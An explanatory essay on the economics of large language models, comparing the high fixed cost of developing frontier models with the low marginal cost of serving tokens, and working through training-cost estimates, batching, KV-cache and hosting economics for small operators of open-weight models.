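# Why frontier AI models are costly to develop and cheap to serve, and whether small operators can profit by hosting open-weight models

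## Fixed, marginal and average cost in the sale of AI models

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and writes a reply. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable ones, called frontier models, and sell access to them to the public and to other businesses. A developer spends heavily for months or years before a new model earns anything, and then spends comparatively little on each answer. Some developers also publish models for anyone to download, so a company that has never developed a model can sell answers too if it has the hardware to run one. Economists' standard terms for costs make the two businesses easier to compare.

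### What developers and hosts sell

A developer first researches designs and training data, mostly by testing them on models much smaller than the one it plans to sell. It then trains the model by processing a huge amount of text on a large cluster of chips. This gradually sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Running it is called inference, or serving, and continues for as long as customers send requests.

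The industry measures a model's work in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters of English text, and 100 tokens are about 75 words. Some models generate long reasoning before the reply, and the reasoning tokens count as output even though the customer never sees them.

Businesses that build products on a model usually buy access by the token. OpenAI's price list for programmers, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for that model. At these prices, a customer who sends a 3,000-token document and gets 1,000 tokens back pays 2.4 cents for the input and 4 cents for the output. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gathered prices for 318 models from OpenRouter, a service that lists many providers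 side by side, and reports input prices from one cent to $150 per million tokens.

Individuals can pay by the month instead. Anthropic charges $20 for its Pro plan and $100 or more for Max, while OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500. Subscribers pay the same however much they use the model, but the cost of serving them rises with use, which is presumably why Anthropic puts weekly limits on its plans. Free users also cost money. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimate that free users accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the computing OpenAI used to serve its models in 2025.

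An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, subject to a licence. A host is a business that loads those weights onto servers it owns or rents and charges for access by the token or by the month, much as a developer does. It may be a large cloud company or two people with one rented server. A host needs no research staff or training run, and the download costs next to nothing, but it does need chips with enough memory to hold the weights, software to manage requests, and customers.

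### Four terms for cost

A fixed cost does not change with the amount sold in the period considered. Rent is the usual example, and OpenStax's textbook chapter *Costs in the Short Run* also counts research and development as a fixed cost. Variable costs, such as wages and raw materials, rise and fall with output. Marginal cost is the extra cost of supplying one more unit. Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units sold, so it includes a share of the fixed cost.

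The chapter illustrates the terms with a barber shop. Space and equipment cost $160 a day, and each barber costs $80. Two barbers give 40 haircuts for $320, an average of $8 each. A third barber raises the day's total to 60 haircuts and $400. The 20 extra haircuts cost $4 each, which is less than the previous average, so the average falls to $6.67. It cannot keep falling in one small shop. A sixth barber adds only four haircuts, at $20 each, and by then the average is rising again.

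### Average cost and volume

For a seller of AI the convenient unit is a million tokens. Suppose, as a simplification, that every million costs the same to supply. Let F be the fixed cost, Q the number of tokens sold, in millions, and c the cost of supplying each million. Total cost is then F + cQ, and dividing by Q gives the average cost:

AC = F/Q + c

As sales grow, fixed cost per unit (F/Q) shrinks towards zero while marginal cost (c) stays the same. Average cost therefore approaches c but always stays above it, so a seller that charges c or less cannot recover its fixed cost at any volume.

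*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models an AI firm with costs of this form. Training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, and serving takes two operations per weight for each token sold. For a model with n weights that trains on d tokens and sells t, where a dollar buys E operations, the total cost is 6nd/E + 2nt/E. The first term is F, and 2n/E is the cost per token served. A larger model costs more both to train and to serve. The serving bill overtakes the training bill once the firm has sold three times as many tokens as the model trained on. The calculation leaves out research and salaries, and it assumes that training data is free and that an operation costs the same in training and serving, so it gives only a rough estimate of the computing bill. Still, it explains how the total serving bill can be very large even when the marginal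 cost is low. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) describes cumulative serving costs as already comparable to training costs, and in some cases higher.

Suppose two businesses sell access to AI models of similar quality. The first developed its model for $1 billion and spends $1 per million tokens to serve it. The second hosts an open-weight model that it downloaded, and spent $100,000 on setup. It spends $3 per million tokens because it is small and its chips are often idle.

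| Tokens sold | Developer's average cost per million | Host's average cost per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $100,001 | $13.00 |
| 100 billion | $10,001 | $4.00 |
| 1 trillion | $1,001 | $3.10 |
| 10 trillion | $101 | $3.01 |
| 100 trillion | $11 | $3.00 |
| 1,000 trillion | $2 | $3.00 |
| 10,000 trillion | $1.10 | $3.00 |

The figures are round, but the developer's cost of $1 per million tokens is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates a cost of $1 to $2 per million tokens for a leading 2025 model, excluding some operating costs. It also estimates that training such a model costs $20 million to $100 million. This is well below $1 billion, but it covers only the computing for a single training run.

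The host gets nearly all the benefit of volume early. Once it has sold a trillion tokens, its average cost per million tokens is within ten cents of its marginal cost, so further volume would save it almost nothing per token. The developer's average cost at that volume is still $1,001. It falls below the host's only after about 500 trillion tokens, when the developer's saving of $2 per million has offset its extra $1 billion of fixed cost. At 1,000 trillion tokens, the developer has spent as much on serving as on development.

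Suppose the host and the developer both charge $5 per million tokens. The host earns $2 above marginal cost on each million, so it recovers its $100,000 fixed cost after 50 billion tokens. The developer earns $4 above marginal cost but must sell 250 trillion tokens, five thousand times as many, to recover its fixed cost.

If the price then falls to $2.50, the host loses 50 cents on every million tokens, and new customers only add to the loss. The developer still earns $1.50 per million tokens towards recovering its $1 billion. It would need to sell about 667 trillion tokens to recover the whole sum, and it may never sell that many, but it does better by selling at $2.50 than by withdrawing the model. The $1 billion is a sunk cost, meaning that no later decision can undo the spending, and OpenStax gives the standard advice to ignore such costs when deciding what to do. The development bill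 therefore doesn't guarantee the host that prices will stay high, though it may deter the developer from training another model.

Free use also raises c. If half of the developer's tokens went to people who pay nothing, the revenue from each million tokens sold would have to cover the cost of producing two million, and c would be $2 instead of $1.

### How the period changes the answer

The host's $3 depends on an assumption about time. Suppose the host rents a server with eight AI chips for $30 an hour, and the server can produce at most 20 million tokens in that hour at a speed customers will accept. The host owes the $30 however many tokens it sells, so within that hour the rent is a fixed cost, and another million tokens costs the host nothing extra as long as the server has spare capacity. The host's average cost per million tokens is $1.50 if it sells 20 million in the hour, $3 if it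 sells 10 million, and $15 if it sells 2 million.

These cases differ in utilisation, the tokens actually sold as a share of what the hardware could produce at an acceptable speed. The $3 in the example is for servers that are half busy. Batching, a technique for serving many users at once, also lowers the cost per token. When the server is full, the next request needs a second server, which costs another $30.

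Over a year, the same rent is a variable cost, because the host can rent more servers as business grows and give some up when it shrinks. OpenStax gives the similar example of a haulage firm that rents its trucks by the day as it needs them and has almost no fixed costs. But if the host signs a one-year lease to get a lower hourly rate, its rent is fixed for that year, and if it buys its servers, the cost is fixed for longer still. Over a long enough period a firm can change everything it pays for, and, as LibreTexts' *Production Cost* puts it, the cost of all inputs is variable. Even the cost of development is variable over several years, because a developer can choose whether to train a successor, although it is fixed with respect to sales of a model that already exists.

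Idle hours matter so much because sellers cannot store tokens. Du points out that the customer uses up a token during inference and cannot resell it, and the seller cannot run its chips at night to answer the next day's questions. Sellers can only try to shift demand to idle hours. OpenAI takes 30 per cent off the price of eligible background requests on some models if the customer accepts a two-hour window for the reply, and 40 per cent for an eight-hour window. A discount of that size makes sense if the work uses chips that would otherwise sit idle.

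### Packaged software and airlines

Software has long combined a high fixed cost with a low marginal cost. Varian (1998), in a set of lecture slides titled *The Information Economy*, describes information goods as expensive to produce and cheap to reproduce, with sunk fixed costs and no significant capacity limits. A company that has written a word processor can supply the millionth copy for almost nothing, without a bigger factory. In the formula, c is close to zero, so average cost keeps falling towards zero as sales grow.

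Like other software, a model's weights cost almost nothing to copy, but each answer the model generates takes up chips and uses electricity, and when the chips are full the seller must find more. Selling tokens is therefore closer to selling airline seats than to selling software. The St. Louis Fed's *The Economics of Flying* (2018) counts aircraft among an airline's fixed costs and fuel and salaries among its variable costs. One more passenger on a half-empty flight adds very little to the cost, as does one more request on a half-idle server. But an airline that wants to carry twice as many people eventually has to fly more planes, and a seat that is empty at take-off can no longer be sold.

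Airlines also show what can happen when sellers with high fixed costs compete on price. The US government stopped regulating fares in 1978, and according to the St. Louis Fed, competition then drove them so low that many airlines covered only their variable costs. An airline in that position keeps flying because it would lose more by staying on the ground, but it does not earn enough to pay for its aircraft. The industry made sustained losses between 1977 and 2009, and mergers between 2005 and 2015 reduced nine major US airlines to four.

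In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur present enterprise software and airlines as two possible futures for AI. Enterprise software has kept gross margins of 75 per cent or more for decades, while airlines typically have net margins of 2 to 4 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because gross margin deducts only the direct cost of serving customers, while net margin deducts all costs, including research and administration. Software is still the more profitable business. Narayanan and Kapur argue that sellers of near-identical tokens will end up charging about what a token costs to produce, which would leave little to pay for development.

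For a developer, the questions are why the fixed cost F is so large and the marginal cost c so small, and whether a model sells enough tokens in its short life to bring the average cost below the price. For a small host, which avoids most of F, the question is whether it can keep rented or purchased chips busy enough to bring its own cost per token below a price set by much larger companies.

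## What it costs to develop a frontier model

The developer in the earlier example spent $1 billion before its first sale. In practice, that money pays for the final training run, the reinforcement learning that follows, data, experiments, failed runs, and research staff's salaries.

None of these costs grows with the number of users. A training run ends with one set of weights, which can serve one customer or a hundred million. A developer with more users tends to spend more on research because it has more money and wants a better next model, but adding users to the current model requires no further experiments.

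### From arithmetic to dollars

Most of the computing in a final run usually goes on pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token of existing text, over and over, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Of the six arithmetic operations that training takes per weight for each token, two are the multiplication and addition by which a weight contributes to the prediction. The other four come from working backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. Researchers also call the weights parameters, so the usual form of the rule is:

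training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which divide their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each token. For these models, the rule counts only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token, but the hardware still has to store all the parameters.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a convenient example because its developer published the inputs. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek (2024) trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives:

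6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Dividing the number of operations by a chip's speed gives the chip-hours needed. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chip, which can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Training never reaches that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 per cent of the peak. At 25 per cent, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, and the run takes 3.7 million chip-hours. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $7.4 million.

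DeepSeek reports that pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.3 million at the same rent. Its chips must therefore have averaged about 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak, the top of Denain and Wu's range. This is plausible because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster. An outsider who knew only the two published inputs would have been wrong by about 40 per cent, which is accurate enough for most purposes. If the rent is also unknown and could be anywhere from $1.50 to $3 an hour, the estimate runs from $4 million to $18 million over the full range of efficiency.

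Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 frontier model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 150 times as many as V3. At V3's efficiency and hardware rental rate, that would cost about $800 million.

When a developer does not disclose a model's size, its training cost can be estimated from the number of chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, basing the chip count partly on satellite images of a data centre in Arizona. Using 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $350 million. Other values within those ranges could easily double or halve the result.

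### Reinforcement learning and data

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems. The model attempts each problem many times, software scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful approaches more likely. Each attempt is a long piece of text, so the developer pays for a lot of inference before the model has any customers.

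*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the energy and chip time used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. During reinforcement learning, the attempts the models generated averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Generating attempts used 87 per cent of the energy in the later training of the larger reasoning model, and the chips that updated the weights were idle about three quarters of the time while they waited for more attempts. That later training used 17 times as much energy as the later training of the model's ordinary version, which answers without long reasoning. Reinforcement learning took 17 per cent of the chip-hours across the whole project.

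The 6 × parameters × tokens rule therefore works less well for a reasoning model. It leaves out the computation used to generate the model's attempts at problems during training, and the chips run further below their peak speed during this step.

Data is harder to price. Developers can collect much of the text for pre-training from the public internet, but they have to filter it and sometimes license it. They also use existing models to write new training material. For Olmo 3 this took 4.9 million chip-hours on a less powerful type of chip, so Morrison and colleagues count it separately. They estimate that it caused 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs combined.

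### Experiments and failed runs

When testing on smaller models, a developer tries different data mixtures, removes one component at a time to see whether it mattered (an "ablation"), and repeats failed runs. It also trains some models it never releases.

Developers rarely publish this cost. Denain and Wu estimated it for three companies by comparing each company's total spending on research computing with the cost of the final training runs behind its released models.

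| Developer | Period of spending | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents the companies filed before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu converted operations into dollars much as in the V3 example, then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for efficiency, rent and any missing training figures. They matched each company's spending to models released about a quarter later, because companies spend the money before they release the model.

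OpenAI's total is less certain. Epoch AI took it from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year ended. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research part $2 billion and the total $5 billion.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 per cent, but this is too low because the total still includes research spending on video. All three figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

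Olmo 3 allows a check that does not depend on financial documents. Excluding data generation, it took 8.34 million chip-hours, of which 82.2 per cent went on development and only 17.8 per cent on final runs. At $2 an hour, the final runs cost $3 million out of a total of about $17 million. Experiments took 68.5 per cent of the hours spent on pre-training and more than 90 per cent at every later stage, where the final runs are short but the developer tries many recipes. In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, which mostly involved pre-training, development took only about half. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that final runs took an even smaller share for Moshi, a model for spoken conversation, at between 0.9 and 15.5 per cent of the computing, depending on the part of the model and the stage of training. Failed runs took only about a tenth of the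 development computing.

Five developers are a small sample, but they differ widely in size and purpose, and each used less than a quarter of its research computing for final runs. As a rough guide, a developer can expect to spend four to ten times the cost of the final run.

### Research staff

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research staff, including their equity, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing leading models of the GPT-4 generation. It put chips and other hardware at 47 to 67 per cent, and energy at only 2 to 6 per cent.

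Computing's share has probably grown since then. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts, staff made up $48 million of the $314 million MiniMax spent in the first nine months of 2025, and $72 million of the $312 million Z.ai spent in the first half of that year. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they are not directly comparable with the 2024 estimate, but that cost was small at both companies.

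### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The full training of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $5.576 million. DeepSeek's report states that this figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. When the figure became widely known in January 2025, many people took it for the whole cost of a model close to the frontier.

If final training made up the same share of research computing for V3 as it did at the three companies in the table, the computing behind V3 cost $25 million to $58 million. This estimate still excludes salaries and assumes that DeepSeek could rent exactly the chips it needed, by the hour.

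DeepSeek had built up its own hardware. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, compared the $6 million to one line in a product's bill of materials and estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. TechSpot reports that the firm also estimated costs of about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for running them. These outside estimates overstate the cost of V3, because DeepSeek shared the chips with the hedge fund that owns it and also used them for trading, serving customers and other models. They better reflect what it costs to build and run a company that can develop a model like V3.

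The reported cost of V3 also leaves out a smaller expense, the development of another DeepSeek model from the R1 series. DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability from that model to V3 in the last stage of training, which is partly why that stage took only 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000.

### How fast the cost has grown

Estimates for OpenAI's older models show how much the cost of a single training run has risen, and how much the estimates differ. The table compares the figures in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which come from Epoch AI's database, with those Grogan (2026) collected in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*.

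| Model | Release | Epoch AI's database | Grogan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $50,000 | $43,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $2.1 million | $4–5 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $41 million | $60–100 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | – | about $500 million |

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a higher figure of 3.5 a year. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown faster, by a factor of five a year since 2020, but a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4, so these two trends roughly account for the growth in cost.

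The cost of the most expensive single training run has grown more slowly than that. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks the record in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that it has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about a doubling each year, whereas growth of 3.5 times a year would have multiplied the cost by more than 60. The record is also well below the $5 billion to $10 billion that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in April 2024 for runs in 2025 or 2026. Poleg's figures are adjusted for inflation and count only hardware wear and energy, so they are lower than the rental price of the same run. Developers may also have trained more expensive models without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate the cost.

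This is partly because developers spent the money on other things. OpenAI had trained each whole-numbered generation of GPT with about a hundred times as much computing as the last, but Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as the exception. It used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI got more out of extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Total budgets kept growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though these figures include the computing that serves customers. Since 2023, the cost of a final training run has been a poor guide to how fast the fixed cost of development is growing.

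### Why developers have to keep paying

An AI developer that stopped after one good model would soon be selling an inferior product. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, from August to December 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. They compare frontier models to infrastructure that depreciates rapidly.

Frontier developers also face pressure from followers, who can use improved methods to reach the same quality for less. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or slightly lower quality from five months earlier. Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, about 11 times as many as V3, and on better chips. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule accounts for nearly all of the gap. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama uses all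 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on a general index of capability since January 2026. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October. Because the lead is so short, a developer that wants to charge more than its followers has to keep releasing better models, and each one requires another round of experiments and another final training run.

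### Do cheap training runs mean that fixed costs are no longer high?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost under $6 million to develop, about a thousandth of what Amodei had predicted. Grogan argues that any disciplined team could have used the same methods, since they were public, and that the supposed barrier around the leading developers was "a pricing structure, not a technical floor".

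The comparison has two faults. First, the $6 million is the cost of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. Epoch AI pointed out at the time that public discussion often confused V3's pre-training with the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1. Second, Amodei was predicting the cost of future frontier models, whereas R1 matched a model that OpenAI had first shown the previous September. The low cost of matching an existing model is compatible with a very high cost for developing the next frontier model.

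The leading developers may waste money, but developers with far less also spend heavily. Grogan argues that investors gain from high spending, because cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft invest in AI developers and then receive much of the money back as payment for computing. If so, the leaders' large budgets do not prove that large budgets are necessary. But MiniMax and Z.ai, which had every reason to economise and could read DeepSeek's published report, still spent well over $100 million each on research computing in about a year. DeepSeek itself, which Grogan presents as an example of thrift, had bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

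Grogan's argument about what the spending buys is stronger. Spending heavily on development does not keep competitors out for long, and a developer that counts on being the only one at a given level of quality will probably be disappointed. But the fact that an advantage is short-lived does not make the next advance cheap to develop.

### The cost of leading and the cost of following

A frontier developer does not know which of its many plausible ideas will work at scale, so it pays for failed experiments as well as successful ones. A follower can read the leader's publications, hire people who have heard what worked, or study how the leader's model behaves. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Followers should therefore need fewer experiments, and final training runs should make up a larger share of their spending. Denain and Wu found weak evidence for this pattern. MiniMax's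 share is higher than OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's is about the same as OpenAI's.

OpenAI spent 23 times as much in total on research computing in 2024 as Z.ai did in the period examined, and 35 times as much as MiniMax did.

A follower can also use a shortcut called distillation, in which it sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This gives the follower worked examples of good reasoning without first having to discover how to produce them. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models in this way. The Decoder gives the output price of Claude Opus 4.6 as $25 per million tokens. At that price, 13 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $650,000, less than half a per cent of what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. Answers five times as long would still cost only $3.25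 million.

It is hard to establish how much followers depend on distilling leading companies' models. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence because a model can learn to do so from AI-written text on the web. DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, released in April 2026, describes distillation between the company's own models but does not confirm any from GPT or Claude.

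A developer that uses distillation still needs a capable model to train. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to a summary of the *DeepSeek-V4 Technical Report*, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as for V3. At V3's efficiency and rental price, pre-training would have cost about $16 million, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. But a follower's own costs keep rising if it wants to stay only a few months behind, and it can only distil from a stronger model that another developer has already paid to create.

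## What it costs to generate one more token

What an answer costs a developer or a host depends heavily on how many other customers the same chip is serving at that moment.

Suppose a customer sends a 1,500-token prompt to a model with 32 billion weights and gets a 1,000-token answer. The model is "dense", meaning that it uses all of its weights for every token. At one byte per weight, it takes up 32 gigabytes (GB), so it fits in the 80 GB of memory on a single Nvidia H100, an older chip that cloud companies still rent out widely.

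### Prefill and decode

The server handles the request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. It already has all 1,500 tokens, so it can process them together, and the chip reads each weight from memory once and uses it for every token. At two operations per weight per token, this requires 96 trillion operations, which take about 70 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes only 13 milliseconds, so the arithmetic determines how long prefill takes.

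These timings use the chip speeds in *Inference economics of language models*, a June 2025 paper from Epoch AI. The paper assumes that an H100 sustains 70 per cent of its peak arithmetic speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 75 per cent of its peak memory speed of 3.3 terabytes a second.

In the second phase, called decode, the model writes the answer. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip must read all 32 GB of weights from memory again for every token. Reading them takes 13 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds. With only one customer, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time. The 1,000-token answer takes 13 seconds, nearly 200 times as long as it took to process the longer prompt.

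Output tokens cost more than input tokens because decode uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than prefill does. According to the Epoch AI paper, prefill uses three to five times as much of that capacity at practical speeds. The paper concludes that input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens, which was roughly OpenAI's pricing for GPT-4o in 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both charge five times as much for output as for input.

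### How batching lowers the cost

While the chip has a weight at hand, it can use it for other customers too. In batching, the server advances many answers by one token at each step, and a single read of the weights serves them all. Let N be the number of weights, p the bytes each one takes up, B the bytes the chip can read per second, C the operations it can perform per second, and b the number of users in the batch. Reading and arithmetic overlap, so each step takes as long as the slower of the two:

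step time = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

Each step produces b tokens, so the chip time per token is the step time divided by b. As long as reading is slower, another user does not lengthen the step, and doubling the batch halves the chip time per token. The two times are equal when

b = pC/2B

N cancels out, so the limit is the same for small and large dense models. For the H100, it is about 280 users. Storing each weight in two bytes instead of one doubles the reading time, but the chip also does 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed, so the limit doesn't change. Beyond 280 users, a larger batch makes everyone's answer slower without making it cheaper. Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches, because different users' tokens use different groups of weights.

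To turn chip time into money, divide the rent by the output:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median listed price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 in November 2026, without a long-term commitment. With one user, the chip produces 77 tokens a second, or 0.28 million an hour, at a cost of $14 per million tokens. With 280 users, it would produce about 79 million an hour, at 5 cents per million. The cost per token is proportional to the rent, which varies a good deal. One provider, Lium, lists the same chip at $1.79 an hour, which would cut both costs by more than half.

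### The KV cache

In practice, the chip runs out of memory long before it reaches 280 users. For every token it reads or writes, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again for each later token. The server stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with the length of the conversation.

Suppose the cache takes a quarter of a megabyte per token, which is typical for a model of this size. The server holds an average of 2,000 tokens per user while it generates an answer (the 1,500-token prompt plus half of the answer), which takes 0.5 GB. The weights leave 48 GB free. If the software needs 8 GB of that, the remaining 40 GB has room for 80 users.

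The cache also takes time to read. At every step the chip must go through each user's cache as well as the weights, and users cannot share a cache. If k is the size of one user's cache in bytes, then as long as memory is the limit,

chip time per token = pN/(B × b) + k/B

This has the same form as average cost, F/Q + c. Reading the weights takes a fixed amount of time per step, which the users share, and each user adds the time needed to read their cache. At $3.92 an hour, the cost per million output tokens is $14.08 divided by the number of users, plus 22 cents.

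| Users in the batch | Cost per million tokens, ignoring the cache | Cost with 2,000 stored tokens per user | Tokens per second for each user, with the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14.08 | $14.30 | 76 |
| 8 | $1.76 | $1.98 | 69 |
| 32 | $0.44 | $0.66 | 52 |
| 80 | $0.18 | $0.40 | 34 |
| 280 | $0.05 | does not fit | – |

With 80 users, the cache accounts for more than half of the cost. The customer's 1,000-token answer costs about 0.04 cents, and the prompt adds less than 0.01 cents.

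The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a new request is always waiting when one finishes, and it ignores the interruptions to decode when the server reads a new prompt. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of batching at Winning Health, a Chinese medical software company. They ran 2,993 medical requests on two Nvidia A800 chips, costed at $1.58 an hour for the pair, and varied how many requests the chips handled at once. The table gives their results for a model with 32 billion weights.

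| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second for each user | Cost of all 2,993 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.0 | $0.61 |
| 16 | 26.0 | $0.36 |
| 32 | 19.9 | $0.25 |
| 64 | 12.8 | $0.19 |
| 128 | 7.2 | $0.17 |

Going from 8 requests to 16 saved 40 per cent, but going from 64 to 128 saved only 10 per cent and nearly halved the speed. These savings are smaller than in the calculation, probably in part because the prompts contained four times as many tokens as the answers, and batching saves little on prefill.

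Zhuang and colleagues also required at least 20 tokens a second for each user, so doctors would not have to wait. The largest setting they tried that met this requirement was 16, so a company with the same standard would pay twice as much as one that could tolerate the slowest setting.

### Speed against cost

A server can also produce tokens faster if the operator splits the weights across several chips, because each chip then reads only its own share. But the chips have to combine their results several times in each of the model's layers. The Epoch AI paper assumes a delay of about 11 microseconds per exchange, even when the chips have almost nothing to send. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a dense model with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers with four exchanges in each. At that rate, the delays alone add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token, so a model generating tokens one at a time cannot produce much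 more than 290 a second, however many chips the operator adds.

*Inference economics of language models* combines these limits in one model. For each speed a user might want, it finds the batch size and number of chips that make the cheapest setup. It assumes that H100s cost $2 an hour and that the cache is not lossily compressed. The next table gives its results for three open-weight models with short contexts. The middle columns describe the setup that would offer the best value to customers who care a great deal about speed, and the last column gives the highest speed possible at any cost.

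| Model | Chips | Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 7 | 136 | 107 | $0.27 | 189 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 247 | 116 | $1.10 | 215 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 58 | 61 | $1.31 | 122 |

The formula for cost per million tokens reproduces these figures. For Llama 3 70B, seven chips cost $14 an hour and serve 136 users at 107 tokens a second each. That makes 52 million tokens an hour, or 27 cents per million. At November's median rent of $3.92 per chip per hour, the cost would be 53 cents per million.

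The last gains in speed are expensive. To generate 189 tokens a second with Llama 3 70B, an operator would have to devote 24 chips to a single user. At $2 per chip per hour, that is $48 an hour for 0.68 million tokens, or about $70 per million. Few customers would pay 260 times as much for less than twice the speed, so operators choose slower speeds.

Two techniques improve the trade-off. Rounding the weights to fewer bits leaves less to read. For Llama 3 70B, going from 16 bits to 8 cuts the estimated cost from 70 cents to 37 cents per million tokens and raises the speed from 83 to 99 tokens a second. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step, which requires reading the large model's weights only once for several tokens. The large model rejects drafts by a rule that keeps the probabilities of the answers exactly the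 same as before. If it accepts each drafted token with a probability of 80 per cent, speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, and raises the cost by only 12 per cent.

The Epoch AI paper compares these predictions with speeds and prices that the testing firm Artificial Analysis collected in 2024. Fireworks, the fastest host using Nvidia chips, sold Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second for 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second for 90 cents. Both speeds were within a factor of two of the maximum predicted by a simple version of the paper's model, which ignores limits on how much data chips can exchange. The prices appeared to be less than twice the cost of renting the chips.

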